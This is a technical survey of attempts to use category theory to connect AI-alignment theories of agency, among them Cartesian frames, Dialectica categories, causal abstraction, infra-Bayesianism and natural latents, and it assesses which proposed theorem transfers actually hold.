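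The inequality doesn't guarantee that a Dial map sends optimal choices to optimal choices, because every Chu morphism is also a Dial map, including the one that sends the seaside road to itself. Unlike a Chu morphism, a Dial map can also send a suboptimal choice to an optimal one. For example, one Dial map sends the seaside road to the country road and the highway to itself, and its backward map sends rain to rain and both cloud and sun to cloud. The second forecast then becomes an even chance of rain or cloud for the two-road driver. The country road is the best of the three roads, but the seaside road that maps to it is worth only 3, against 5 for the highway.

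The operations on agents change too. Transposing a frame swaps the agent and the environment, but in Dial the inequality would then point the wrong way, so the dual also negates the entries. The driver's dual is therefore an opponent who picks the weather and wants the driver to score low.

Teams change even more in Dial. In the earlier voting example, only 2 of the 256 pairs of functions for Jack and Kate satisfied the equation, so the team's frame had two columns. The tensor in Dial keeps all 256 pairs and combines Jack's entry with Kate's. This works for truth values, which can be combined with "and", but there is no obvious way to combine two different worlds into one. De Paiva proves that including Chu in Dial preserves sums and products. Between the two tensors there is only a map in one direction, so a theorem about teams of frames may fail for teams in Dial.

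Two later constructions connect these definitions. Shulman (2018), in *The 2-Chu-Dialectica construction and the polycategory of multivariable adjunctions*, treats equality as the inequality of an order in which each value is comparable only with itself. Chu and Dialectica are then cases of one construction, and their tensors look different because each makes different extra assumptions. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues (2024), in *On a Fibrational Construction for Optics, Lenses, and Dialectica Categories*, build maps in layers that alternate in direction. A lens has a forward map and a backward map, and a map in DSets adds a third, forward layer, the implication between entries. Neither construction involves best responses.

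### Making optimality an entry

A Dialectica matrix can represent optimality if its columns are possible futures instead of kinds of weather. The rows are the roads, and the columns are all the functions k that give each road a payoff. The entry is 1 if the road maximises k and 0 if it doesn't. This matrix encodes the open game's best-response rule for a driver who can't look outside. For a Dial map (g, h) between two such matrices, if a maximises h(k), then g(a) must maximise k.

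No such map runs from the two-road driver to the three-road driver:

1. For each of the three roads, choose a future in which that road alone is best.
2. The backward map turns this future into one for the two-road driver, who has at least one best road in it.
3. By the condition, the forward map must send that road to the one chosen in step 1.
4. The forward map would therefore have to reach three roads from two, which is impossible.

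Maps also exist in the other direction. In one, the forward map sends the seaside road to itself and the other two roads to the highway, and the backward map gives each of the three roads the payoff of its image. If a road is best among the three, its image is best among the two. As with the frames, the forward map works because it reaches every option.

The same matrices don't work in DSets, because the backward map can also depend on a. For any road a, it can return a future in which the other road is better. Then a is never best, so the condition "if a is best, then g(a) is best" holds trivially for every g. Coplay in an open game uses the same freedom, since the payoff a fragment returns can depend on what the fragment observed. A definition that gives the backward map this freedom therefore needs a separate rule for best responses, such as the one in Hedges's maps between games.

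## Who has proposed category theory as a translator between alignment theories?

De Paiva gave the May 2021 talk on Dialectica categories at an online summit called Finding the Right Abstractions. The summit grew out of exchanges between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, and the Topos Institute, a nonprofit for applied category theory that Spivak and Brendan Fong set up in 2019. Topos already hoped to apply its mathematics to agents, and its *Spring 2021 Report* (2021) describes Dialectica categories and Chu spaces as tools for modelling agency and systems of many agents.

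### The 2021 summit

Spivak, Garrabrant and the safety researcher Andrew Critch organised the summit, with $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) describes a "hammer and nail situation" in which category theorists had tools for building abstractions and many safety researchers wanted better abstractions of intelligence, agency and optimisation. The safety researchers came from MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Pactum AI, a company that automates contract negotiations. The category theorists came from Topos, Stanford, Oxford, Johns Hopkins and the University of California, Riverside.

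Hirsh, a category theorist who attended as the official recorder, summarises 14 lectures. Most introduced one theory each to people from the other field. Wentworth explained abstraction as the information that stays relevant far away, and Smithe introduced statistical games. Baez suggested modelling intelligent systems as open systems, which, like a mobile phone but unlike a Turing machine, constantly exchange inputs and outputs with their surroundings.

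Two lectures came closer to translation. Stuart Armstrong organised his "generalised models", which allow for how much a model of the world leaves undefined, as a category and connected them to Cartesian frames. Myers compared three views of what is real. In the first, there is only one model of the world. In the second, many models are equivalent, and what is real is whatever they all preserve. In the third, the models are not equivalent, and the mathematics has to include how they disagree. Theories of agency fit the third view, since a Cartesian frame has no probabilities to match an infra-Bayesian belief. But Hirsh's account of Myers's talk covers only models of the world in general.

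The organisers wanted researchers in each field to learn how those in the other think and to find possible collaborations, and Hirsh judges that they succeeded. They did not promise a full way to translate between the fields. The Topos Institute's *Seminars and workshops so far* (2021), written two months later, also describes the summit as a way to start conversations, with many introductory talks.

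### Questions without tools

Hirsh noticed that in conversations between lectures, a safety researcher would pose a problem and someone else, often a category theorist, would question its central concept. In one exchange, the safety researcher wanted to control AI, and the category theorist asked whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature or the temperature controls the thermostat. Spivak (2021) asked the same question in the lecture *Cultivating Strategies*. Spivak also objected to utility functions, because they require a space of possibilities and we should first understand how that space forms. Spivak offered a theory of interacting systems based on polynomial functors, but left open how to use it for alternatives to control.

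Hirsh sympathised with the category theorists but could see why safety researchers might find this frustrating. In most of the conversations, Hirsh heard no one explicitly try to move from questioning a concept to providing a tool.

Hirsh nevertheless defends the habit by comparing it with how mathematicians have handled paradoxes. Russell's paradox arises if every description defines a set, because the set of all sets that don't contain themselves would contain itself exactly when it didn't. Set theorists dropped the assumption and listed permitted ways to build new sets from old ones. In the Banach–Tarski paradox, a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size, which is impossible if every piece has a volume. Measure theorists therefore specify which sets have a volume. In both cases, mathematicians replaced a universal assumption with a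 structure that served the same purpose, and Hirsh hopes for similar replacements for universal ideas of truth, intelligence and control.

Hirsh's third example, Gödel's incompleteness theorems, fits less well. Hirsh suggests giving up the assumption that every statement is true or false and studying deductions instead, but Gödel's theorems also hold for constructive logics, which don't make that assumption. The two better examples show what the conversations lacked. Russell derived a contradiction, and set theorists then supplied the missing structure, but the question about the thermostat comes with neither a contradiction nor the missing structure.

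Finite factored sets are Hirsh's clearest example of the strategy. Pearl's theory of causation takes its variables as given, whereas Garrabrant includes the division of the world into variables in the structure, which makes it possible to prove some causal relations from statistical data. But Garrabrant is a safety researcher, so this success is weak evidence that safety researchers need category theorists to apply the strategy.

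Hirsh proposed a second summit, Testing the Right Abstractions, where both groups would apply some of the abstractions to see whether any suited the job. It probably never took place. In November 2026, the Topos Institute's *Work / Videos* page listed the first summit but no successor, and no public trace of a second has turned up elsewhere. Some of the participants did go on to related work. The preparatory material included a conversation about AI safety and category theory between Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety work, and David Dalrymple, later the first director of Safeguarded AI. Baez lists Myers, Libkind and Spivak together on one of that programme's projects.

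### Hopes for a dictionary

The claim that functors can translate theorems across domains implies the strongest grade of connection, a transported theorem. Mathematicians have many examples besides the disc and its boundary circle. Stone duality, for instance, matches Boolean algebras, which describe the logic of "and", "or" and "not", with certain topological spaces, and reverses the direction of the maps between them. But alignment researchers repeat the claim without specifying a pair of agent theories, a functor between them or a theorem to translate.

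One proposal from the alignment community is to build a dictionary between theories of agency, governance, biology and cooperative AI, modelled on the Langlands program, which connects number theory with apparently distant parts of mathematics. The dictionary would not reduce any of these fields to another. The plan is to borrow diagrams from category theory, leave most of the rigour for later, and check the results with experts or simulations. The proposal includes a warning against generalising when no specific problem calls for it.

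The comparison with Langlands sets a high standard. That program consists of precise conjectures, and some of the proved cases have been used to prove other theorems. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by establishing part of such a correspondence. The proposal for agents has so far produced observations that suggest plausible translations between fields, such as that biologists and alignment researchers both define agents in ways that resemble feedback control.

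A more cautious view in the same community is that category theory may eventually give serious insight into agency but is still far from doing so. On this view, existing work on open systems is a small part of what is needed, and a more direct search for the mathematics of agents is likely to produce results sooner.

Category theorists gave a similar picture in March 2026. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, a thread on a chat server for category theorists, a user named Moby-Dick (2026) asked who else was applying category theory to alignment. Moby-Dick had suggested Patrik Eklund's "lative logic", which Eklund developed to prevent a system from rewriting its own rules. Baez pointed to Safeguarded AI but added that it was not exactly about alignment. Jonty Male added agent foundations, the search for the right definitions of agents and concepts, and reported growing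 use of category theory in work on natural latents and infra-Bayesianism. None of the three named a translation between two theories, though this was a conversation on one afternoon and not a survey.

### Architectures as diagrams, agents as functors

De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) make the most detailed proposal in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*. They observe that existing theories don't explain how an agent from one formalism could be "translated, embedded, or approximated within another". Their framework is meant to compare reinforcement learning (RL), AIXI, active inference and other designs. It extends Arbib's 1970s work on a categorical theory of machines to agents.

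They compare architectures, the blueprints of agents, before comparing the agents themselves. In one example, two doctors follow the same routine of observing, deciding, acting and evaluating. The first can conclude that one disease is really two and build a separate model of each. The second can only adjust numbers, such as lowering the estimate of a treatment's effectiveness from 80% to 60%. The doctors share a syntax layer, which describes how the steps connect, but differ in their knowledge layer, which describes what they can store and how they can change it. A third layer contains constraints that every agent with the architecture must satisfy.

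Each of the first two layers is a category, defined by a list of types (the wires of a string diagram), a list of boxes, and any equations between diagrams. The syntax layer for RL has types for states S, actions A, experience E and learned parameters Θ, and three boxes:

- Policy: S ⊗ Θ → A
- Interaction: S ⊗ A → E
- Update: Θ ⊗ E → Θ

The arrows of the category are the diagrams one can draw with these boxes. Wires can also split, merge, start and stop, which makes this a hypergraph category. The knowledge layer contains only parameters, experience and an update box. A table lists which syntax wires carry which kinds of knowledge.

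These boxes fit almost any system that learns from feedback, so four constraints have to single out RL: the stored knowledge estimates future reward, updates move this estimate towards a solution of the Bellman equation, the policy uses it, and each new experience depends only on the current state and action.

An agent is a pair of functors, one from each layer, into a category of concrete processes. The functors assign a set to each wire and a process to each box, and they respect composition in sequence and in parallel. For Q-learning with a table, Θ becomes the set of all possible tables, and Update becomes the Q-learning rule. Suppose an entry is 3, a new experience gives a target of 5.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. The rule changes the entry to 3 + 0.1 × (5.5 − 3) = 3.25 and leaves the other entries unchanged.

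The updates in the two layers also have to agree. With a table they are identical, but de los Riscos and colleagues acknowledge that with a neural network they generally differ. For example, suppose a network with a single weight w = 3 estimates two values as w and 2w, so 3 and 6. The knowledge layer requires the first to become 3.25 and the second to stay at 6. But the network can reach 3.25 only by raising w, which also raises the second value to 6.5. The strict definition of an RL agent therefore excludes most RL agents that use neural networks. De los Riscos and colleagues suggest a weaker condition but have not worked it out.

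The definition also excludes the agent with a table. In a hypergraph category, one can bend a wire by creating a linked pair of wires from nothing and then ending one of them together with an incoming wire. The bent wire equals a straight one, and any functor of the required kind preserves this equality.

1. With functions, or with random processes whose probabilities sum to 1, the only way to end wires is to discard their values.
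2. The bent wire therefore discards whatever comes in.
3. What comes out at the free end can't depend on what came in.
4. By the equation, what comes out is what came in, so the wire can carry only one possible value.

The knowledge layer is a hypergraph category, so each type of knowledge could have only one value, while a Q-table can take infinitely many. The second functor of the worked example therefore can't exist as defined. The same problem arises with ordinary sets and with both probabilistic categories that de los Riscos and colleagues suggest as settings for agents. One possible repair is to let wires split and stop but not merge or start freely, as in a Markov category, where arrows behave like random processes.

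### AIXI and schema-based learning

RL is the only architecture with a worked agent:

| Architecture | Types and boxes | Constraints | Worked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Given | Four, in symbols | Q-learning with a table |
| Causal reinforcement learning | Given | In words | None |
| Schema-based learning | Given | Left to a companion paper | None |
| AIXI | Given | In words | None |
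| Active inference | Planned | Planned | Planned |

AIXI's syntax layer has boxes that build a predictive model, choose an action, interact with the environment and extend the history. Its knowledge layer contains a set of possible environments, a weight for each, and a box that mixes them into one prediction. De los Riscos and colleagues conclude that AIXI combines simple, centralised wiring with very rich knowledge. But they have yet to formalise the constraints that distinguish AIXI, such as considering every computable environment and giving more weight to simpler ones. Without those constraints, AIXI has the same wires and boxes as a program that bets on a coin by weighing two hypotheses about it. Formalising them will require a category that can handle semimeasures, whose probabilities can sum to less than one.

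Schema-based learning, which Corbacho and Arbib have worked on since the 1990s, stores knowledge in many reusable units instead of one set of parameters. De los Riscos and colleagues reach it from causal RL in five steps: they split up the inputs and outputs, allow many models, add specialised modules, add memory, and separate body from mind. They list new types and boxes for each step, but they don't construct the functors that would connect one step to the next. In a table they describe as an informal comparison, they rate schema-based learning above RL and causal RL for reusing information and for continual learning. Their companion paper, *Towards Schema-based Learning from a Category-Theoretic Perspective* (2026), relies on the comparative framework for comparisons with other kinds of agent.

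### Theorems without proofs

The diagrams already show which parts of one theory correspond to which parts of another. For example, the parameters that RL updates after each experience correspond roughly to AIXI's history and weights. De los Riscos and colleagues also promise embeddings and results carried from one theory to another, mostly in an appendix with 17 theorems and a corollary. They prove none of these, and list the proofs among their most immediate tasks.

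Two of the theorems relate RL to causal RL, which adds a causal model where the agent can try out interventions. The first is that RL embeds in causal RL. A natural embedding, which would send RL's parameters to the policy's parameters paired with the causal model, conflicts with RL's first constraint. That constraint requires that stored knowledge estimate future reward, which the causal model doesn't do. Causal RL's constraints are stated only in words, so nobody can yet check whether any embedding respects them. The second theorem is that causal RL reduces to RL when the causal structure is forgotten, but it assumes that a suitable map exists.

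The first theorem in the appendix is false as printed. It states that if a map from an architecture A to an architecture B sends A's constraints to constraints of B, then every agent of A yields an agent of B. For a counterexample, let A be RL without the fourth constraint and B be RL with it. The identity map meets the hypotheses, but an agent whose environment depends on the distant past satisfies A's constraints and not B's. In this example, the opposite direction works, since every agent of B is also an agent of A. The main text uses this opposite direction. It composes functors to turn agents of B into candidate agents of A, which must then be checked against A's constraints.

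Three of the statements are versions of the Yoneda lemma, a standard result that the arrows into an object determine it up to isomorphism. They hold in every category, so we learn nothing specific to agents from them. Another theorem is that AIXI can't be split into independent modules, but its proof would need the constraints that are still informal.

De los Riscos and colleagues also outline a way to move theorems between architectures. The first step is the usual way to apply a theorem: translate its hypotheses into an agent's terms and attach evidence that the agent satisfies them. A lemma then carries the evidence from an agent of architecture B to the corresponding agent of architecture A, provided that the translation keeps the evidence valid, which is the hard part. They have marked the section describing this method as deprecated and intend to rebuild it. Elsewhere they concede that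 there is "no theory yet describing property preservation or transfer across architectures", and they leave functors to categorical cybernetics and other approaches as medium-term work.

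## Has any theorem crossed from one research program to another?

The transfer theorems that de los Riscos and colleagues list still lack proofs, but other researchers have proved links between theories. The earliest of these links concerns Cartesian frames.

### Generalised models and Cartesian frames

The generalised models that Stuart Armstrong presented at the 2021 summit describe the world by features, such as colour or temperature, and give a weight to each combination of feature values. The weights are like probabilities but need not add up to 1. A morphism between two models is a relation between their combinations that is compatible with the weights.

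In 2021 Armstrong defined a functor from some of these models to Chu(W), the category of Cartesian frames over W. It covers models whose combinations have the form (a, e, w), where a is an option for the agent, e an option for the environment and w a world. There must also be a frame for which the weight Q(a, e, w) is positive exactly when a·e = w, so a and e together determine w. The morphisms between these models are the relations that come from a frame morphism (g, h) and are compatible with the weights. The functor sends each model to its frame and each relation to its pair (g, h).

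Every frame comes from at least one model, because we can spread equal weights over the cells of its matrix. For the driver with two roads and three kinds of weather, each cell gets 1/6. Morphisms are harder. Given a morphism (g, h) from C to D, Armstrong starts with any suitable weights for C and defines weights for D by

Q_D(b, f, w) = Q_C(g⁻¹(b), h(f), w) / n(f).

Here g⁻¹(b) is the set of options that g sends to b, and n(f) is the number of columns that h sends to the same place as f.

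The formula fails for the driver who discovers a country road. No road in the first frame maps to the country road, so it gets a weight of 0 in all weather, but the definition requires a positive weight for the world that each combination of road and weather leads to. The same problem arises in the other direction when h misses a column of C. Armstrong's proof therefore covers only morphisms whose two functions are both onto. One repair is to store the matrix separately and allow a weight of 0 for combinations that never occur. Every morphism then comes from some pair of models, but the starting weights can no longer be chosen freely.

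The functor discards the features and the weights, so the driver's two weather forecasts give the same frame although they favour different roads. The functor does respect coarsening, so we can merge worlds before or after passing to the frame with the same result. Armstrong also warns that the two theories use some words differently. For example, an "environment" is a column in a frame but a triple (a, e, w) in a generalised model.

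The functor is an embedding in the loose sense that it represents a restricted class of generalised models as frames. It lets us apply theorems about frames to those models, such as the theorem that no set of worlds is both controllable and observable. But these theorems apply only to the model's frame and ignore its weights, which are the reason for using a generalised model. Armstrong did not derive any such result, and no later theorem is known to use the functor.

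### When does a good controller contain a model?

According to a slogan from 1970s cybernetics, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Control theorists later proved several precise versions, known together as the internal model principle. Many cognitive scientists instead use "internal model" to mean Bayesian beliefs about hidden causes. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a connection between the two meanings.

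The argument starts in categorical systems theory, with systems that display their whole state. A system M is a model of a system X if there is a map of systems from X to M that is surjective on states and, at each state of X, surjective on inputs. For example, a 12-hour clock is a model of a 24-hour clock. It shows less, but what it shows continues to match the 24-hour clock as both run. The definition is broad enough to include trivial cases. A wall clock in a greenhouse is a model of the combined system of the clock and the tomatoes, although it shows nothing about the tomatoes.

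A regulation problem has an environment, a plant (the thing under control) and a set of target states. Suppose the weather outside a room cycles through dry day, dry night, wet day and wet night. The room is the plant, and its states are comfortable, hot and cold. The room is hot one step after the heater is on by day, cold one step after the heater is off at night, and comfortable otherwise. The heater senses only the room's state. It turns off after a hot reading, turns on after a cold one, and flips its setting after a comfortable one. From any of the 24 starting states, the room becomes comfortable within four steps and stays comfortable, with the heater off by day and on at night.

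The theorem needs three assumptions, all of which hold here:

1. The environment runs by itself, the plant responds to the environment and the controller, and the controller responds only to the plant.
2. The controller succeeds. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters a certain set of target states, S\*, and never leaves.
3. Inside S\*, the controller's next state doesn't depend on the plant. The heater satisfies this because the room is always comfortable there, so the heater just alternates.

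The controller is then a model of the whole system as it behaves inside S\*. The proof uses the map that keeps the controller's state and drops the rest. This map is onto the controller states that occur in S\*, and by the third assumption it respects the dynamics.

Control theorists usually want the stronger conclusion that the controller models the environment. To get it, they add a fourth assumption, that each state of the environment occurs in exactly one state of S\*. In the example, the weather determines the rest of the state, so the heater models the weather, with "off" for both kinds of day and "on" for both kinds of night. But if the room also had a lamp that alternated regardless of the weather, each stage of the weather could occur with the lamp on or off, and the assumption would fail. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate.

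The third assumption is strong too. If random draughts disturb the room and the target allows some margin of error, a good heater has to keep reacting to the temperature, so it never runs without that input.

### From a model to a belief

Bayesian filtering tracks a hidden state that changes over time. At each step, the filter predicts how the hidden state will change and uses an observation to revise its belief about that state. To interpret a physical system as a Bayesian filter, we assign a belief to each of the system's states and describe how the hidden state changes and produces observations. The interpretation is consistent if the system always updates to a state whose assigned belief is the one Bayesian filtering requires.

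This definition comes from earlier work with Markov categories. Baltieri and colleagues use the category of sets and relations in which every input has at least one possible output. A belief is then a set of possibilities without probabilities.

**Theorem.** If M is a model of X and neither system has inputs, then M has a consistent interpretation as a Bayesian filter that tracks X.

*Proof.* Let μ be the map from states of X to states of M.

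1. When M is in state m, let its belief B(m) be the set of all states of X that μ sends to m. For the heater, "on" means "dry night or wet night". B(m) is never empty because μ is onto.
2. Blur the dynamics of X by replacing the true next state with every state that μ can't distinguish from it. A dry night really leads to a wet day, but the blurred version allows a dry day too.
3. Let m′ be M's next state. Since μ respects the dynamics, every state in B(m) has the same blurred set of successors, B(m′).
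4. Let the observation be the current state of X. Whichever state in B(m) it turns out to be, the belief about the next state is B(m′).
5. This is also the belief that step 1 assigns to M's next state, so the physical update and the Bayesian update agree. ∎

Together with the internal model principle, this means that every controller that meets the first three assumptions can be interpreted as a Bayesian filter that tracks the system it belongs to. If the fourth assumption also holds, the controller can also be interpreted as a Bayesian filter that tracks its environment.

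Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge that these filters are simple. The observation never changes the posterior, even though it reveals the complete state of the modelled system. This works only because the filter tracks the blurred dynamics. With the true dynamics, observing a dry night would make a wet day certain, and the heater has no state for that belief. The beliefs for different states also never overlap, while an ordinary Bayesian could move from "rain or cloud" to "cloud or sun". Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian interpretation is more general than a control theorist's model.

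The result still counts as a transported theorem. The original theorem is the internal model principle, the translation turns each model into an interpretation, and the new theorem is about Bayesian filters. The paper does not present the translation as a functor, but the beliefs compose correctly. For example, a 6-hour clock is a model of a 12-hour clock, which is a model of a 24-hour clock. When the 6-hour clock shows 1, the 24-hour clock may show 1, 7, 13 or 19, whether we work this out directly or through the 12-hour clock.

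The proof did not require category theory. The paper's version uses positivity, a general property of Markov categories, while the version above only tracks elements of sets. The general version may be useful later, since Baltieri and colleagues expect much of their account to extend to other kinds of dynamical system, including random ones.

It is debatable whether the theorem connects two alignment programs. It starts from a branch of 1970s control theory and leads to a definition developed for studying when a physical system counts as a Bayesian reasoner. Neither was designed for AI alignment, and the paper's motivation comes from cybernetics and cognitive science.

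However, the paper relies on categorical systems theory, and ARIA, which funds Safeguarded AI, supported Capucci, one of the paper's authors. The paper also addresses whether success at a task requires an internal model, a question that matters for agent theory. In the chat thread Moby-Dick started in March 2026, Jonty Male listed it among the papers people were discussing at a conference.

The case against counting this result as a crossing is more convincing. It links control theory to Bayesian accounts of cognition, and none of the alignment theories with its own account of agency, such as Cartesian frames or infra-Bayesianism, gained a theorem. Some alignment researchers showed interest in the result at a conference, but it is unclear whether any later proof uses it.

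### Causal abstraction

A causal model has variables, arrows that show which variables directly affect which, and a mechanism that sets each variable from its direct causes. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and sets its value directly. One causal model is an abstraction of another if it has less detail but still correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use this idea to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

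Suppose a dimmer has settings from 0 to 3, and the lamp is dim at 0 and 1 and bright at 2 and 3. We can merge the settings into "low" and "high", because both settings in each group have the same effect on the lamp. Merging 1 and 2 into "middle" would not work, because "set the dimmer to middle" could make the lamp either dim or bright.

Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, write this condition as a natural transformation. The arrows between variables generate a Markov category of string diagrams, and a causal model is a functor that sends each diagram to probabilities. An abstraction consists of a functor from high-level diagrams to low-level ones and a natural transformation from low-level values to high-level values. Naturality requires that running the detailed mechanism, then merging values, gives the same result as merging first, then running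 the simple mechanism.

They use this definition to extend a theorem about the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for reasoning about interventions. The extended theorem is that applying the rules to a simplified graph gives valid results for the detailed one. Its proof resembles the argument about the disc and the circle:

1. Each rule applies only when certain variables are separated in the simplified graph.
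2. By an earlier theorem of Fritz and Klingler, those variables are then disconnected in a string diagram once certain wires are removed.
3. The functor preserves disconnection, so the variables are separated in the detailed graph too.
4. The rule therefore holds there.

Both graphs belong to the same theory of causation, so this result has the form of a transported theorem but doesn't cross between research programs. In 2023, Anand and colleagues had already proved the case where a graph is simplified by merging variables. Englberger and Dhami also allow deleting a variable, as long as it isn't a common cause of two others.

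In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) found errors in the foundations of Englberger and Dhami's paper. One was the claim that, for any two sets of variables, only one diagram leads from the first to the second if each mechanism appears at most once. But if X causes Y, there are two such diagrams from X to Y. One feeds the given value of X into the mechanism for Y. The other discards that value, generates a new one from X's mechanism, and feeds that in instead.

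Even with this fixed, the paper's main theorem, that the categorical definition is equivalent to a standard one, fails. Lorenz and Tull give a counterexample that works like a switch that is always on and controls two lamps. A simpler model leaves out the switch and treats the lamps as independent. Every intervention on the lamps has the same effect in both models, so the simpler model is an abstraction in the standard sense. But translating its diagram piece by piece gives each lamp its own copy of the switch, while the detailed diagram has only one, so the categorical definition excludes the simpler model.

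The extended theorem about the do-calculus also relies on the claim about unique diagrams, so the part about deleted variables needs rechecking. The 2023 proof supports the part about merged variables.

Lorenz and Tull replace the definition with one based on queries, which are questions asked of a model, such as "what happens to Y if we set X?" An abstraction has to match queries at the two levels, but it doesn't have to match individual mechanisms. Several definitions from the literature are special cases of this one. The corrected version of Englberger and Dhami's definition is a stricter kind of abstraction that also matches mechanisms, and Lorenz and Tull work out exactly when it applies. They leave open how many abstractions of practical interest meet the stricter condition.

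The definitions they unify all come from research on causal models, so this is an embedding within one field. It is also the clearest example of later use, since the 2026 paper corrects the 2025 one and explains where its definition fits. The first error was easy to show with diagrams because the counterexample has only two variables.

Englberger and Dhami also describe sparse autoencoders, tools that separate the overlapping concepts in a neural network, as a search for a suitable natural transformation. They give no theorem with this description, so for now it only translates sparse autoencoders into the language of category theory.

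### Infra-Bayesianism, factored sets and imprecise probability

Infra-Bayesian beliefs differ from ordinary credal sets in the offset b in each evaluator λE_μ[f] + b. *Kosoy’s infrabayesian monad □ is given by P+∘Δ∘(−+2)*, a post on an alignment forum, builds these beliefs from standard parts. It adds two special outcomes to the set of possible outcomes, forms probability distributions over the enlarged set, and then takes non-empty sets of those distributions. In one reading, one special outcome ends the game immediately with the best possible result, and the other ends it with the worst.

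Adding two outcomes, one with a payoff of 1 and one with a payoff of 0, can absorb the offset b. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, λ = 0.6 and b = 0.3. The evaluator's value, 0.6 × E_μ[f] + 0.3, is then the expected payoff under an ordinary distribution in which the game continues with probability 0.6, ends with a payoff of 1 with probability 0.3, and ends with a payoff of 0 with probability 0.1. This works whenever λ and b are not negative and add up to at most 1. With this restriction, infra-Bayesian beliefs look like credal sets over two more outcomes, so theorems about credal sets might carry over.

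Nobody seems to have carried a theorem over in this way. In early December 2026, a preprint search and a web search for infra-Bayesianism together with either monads (the kind of construction in the post's title) or Markov categories found no such theorem, though two searches can easily miss something. Male reported that such work is growing but named no papers on it.

*Compositional imprecise probability*, a post on the website LocalCharts, also discusses a technical obstacle in connection with infra-Bayesian priors. Markov categories work for probabilities and for sets of possibilities, but combining the two breaks the interchange law for string diagrams, because the order of two apparently separate steps can matter. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and an adversary picks heads or tails. If the adversary picks first, the pick matches the coin with probability 1/2. If the coin is tossed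 first and the adversary can see it, the probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) restore the law in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* by naming every source of uncertainty and tracking the names. An imprecise coin toss becomes a variable whose probability is unspecified. Their programming language checks the names automatically. This could be useful for infra-Bayesianism, but they aim to handle imprecise probability with existing software.

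*A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks* (2026) defines a common structure for several ways of measuring uncertainty and proves that two of them, interval probability and bipolar possibility theory, are equivalent in that structure. Neither is a theory of agency, although agents could use either to represent their beliefs.

No comparable result has turned up for finite factored sets. Readers on alignment forums have noticed similarities between factored sets, causal models and the networks behind natural latents. They have also asked whether the rules for reasoning about natural latents hold in every Markov category. So far there are no proofs for any of this.

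### Natural latents without category theory

The main theorem about natural latents has crossed into another theory, but by a different route. In the version of Wentworth and Lorell, Λ and Λ′ are hidden variables that help explain some observables:

- Λ is a mediator if the observables are independent once we know Λ.
- Λ′ is redundant if each observable alone determines it.

Any mediator then determines any redundant variable, because a mediator carries everything the observables share and a redundant variable is something they all share. A natural latent has both properties, so two natural latents for the same observables determine each other. The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are met with small errors. For instance, the majority result in 1,000 tosses of a biased coin can nearly always be worked out from another 1,000 tosses, with about 0.06 bits of uncertainty left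 on average, so the coin's bias also nearly determines the majority result.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, another forum post, proves a version of the theorem with no probabilities. A Solomonoff inductor predicts by weighing all programs that fit the data, as AIXI does. In the post's story, two inductors, a customer and a bartender, have seen the same drinks. The customer points at one and asks for another of the same kind. The theorem helps explain how they can agree on what "the same kind" means without exchanging vast amounts of data.

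The post replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that produces the string x. Suppose ten drinks follow a recipe that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and each also has 5,000 bits of random detail.

- **Mediation:** the recipe and the ten sets of details must form a nearly shortest description of all the drinks together, which here takes 51,000 bits.
- **Redundancy:** the recipe and one set of details must form a nearly shortest description of that drink alone, which here takes 6,000 bits.

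If the customer's summary Λ meets the first condition and the bartender's summary Λ′ meets the second, then a short program can compute Λ′ from Λ. Formally,

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where ε and ε′ measure how far the two descriptions are from the shortest possible. If both summaries meet both conditions, each can be computed from the other by a short program.

The proof uses essentially the same diagrams as the probabilistic one, but each diagram now stands for an inequality between complexities instead of an approximate statement about probabilities. The post re-proves the three rules the argument needs for changing one diagram into another, and the old argument then works in the new setting.

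This theorem is transported in a looser sense than the one about the disc. The post reuses the proof, after checking that the rules it uses still hold, instead of carrying the conclusion across with a functor. Category theorists do something similar when they prove a result once with string diagrams and apply it in every category that obeys the rules. A fully categorical version would have to deal with the logarithmic errors, since string diagrams in a Markov category normally express exact equations.

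A reviewer commenting on the post points out that it contains no rigorous example of a natural latent in the new sense. The reviewer suggests building one by running a fixed program on random inputs, and expects the program to be the latent. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, so real agents could only approximate these latents. The post handles several kinds of drink by a method that has no counterpart yet in the probabilistic theory, and leaves adapting the method to that theory for later.

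The post also carries over only the deterministic form of natural latents, not the weaker stochastic form. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, but they later found a fatal flaw in it, and the problem remains open.

Still, the result connects natural latents with the theory of prediction behind AIXI, and alignment researchers use both to study agents. It comes closer to carrying a theorem from one theory of agency to another than anything in the categorical literature, although it covers how agents form concepts, not how they choose actions.

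### Are embeddings too cheap?

If a formalism can represent almost anything, we learn very little from a proof that it represents some theory of agency. Pratt's universality result makes Chu spaces an extreme case. A milder version of the objection holds for Armstrong's functor, because it applies only to the generalised models chosen to behave like frames. The match between the two theories was therefore partly built in.

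The π₁ functor was useful because it discarded so much information. An embedding in a very expressive formalism usually preserves everything, so the original problem stays as hard as it was. To get a theorem from such an embedding, someone has to find a result about the larger formalism that is relevant to agents and hard to prove directly.

One reply is that a shared language can be useful before anyone uses it to move a theorem from one program to another. Baltieri and colleagues restated the internal model principle as a claim about maps of systems and noticed that the controller models the whole system even without the fourth assumption, which they regard as the stronger result. Lorenz and Tull found that two definitions of causal abstraction that had looked the same were different. Smithe's theorem about Bayesian lenses gives one rule for composing inferences in both discrete and continuous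 probability. None of these mathematical gains depends on moving a theorem between theories of agency.

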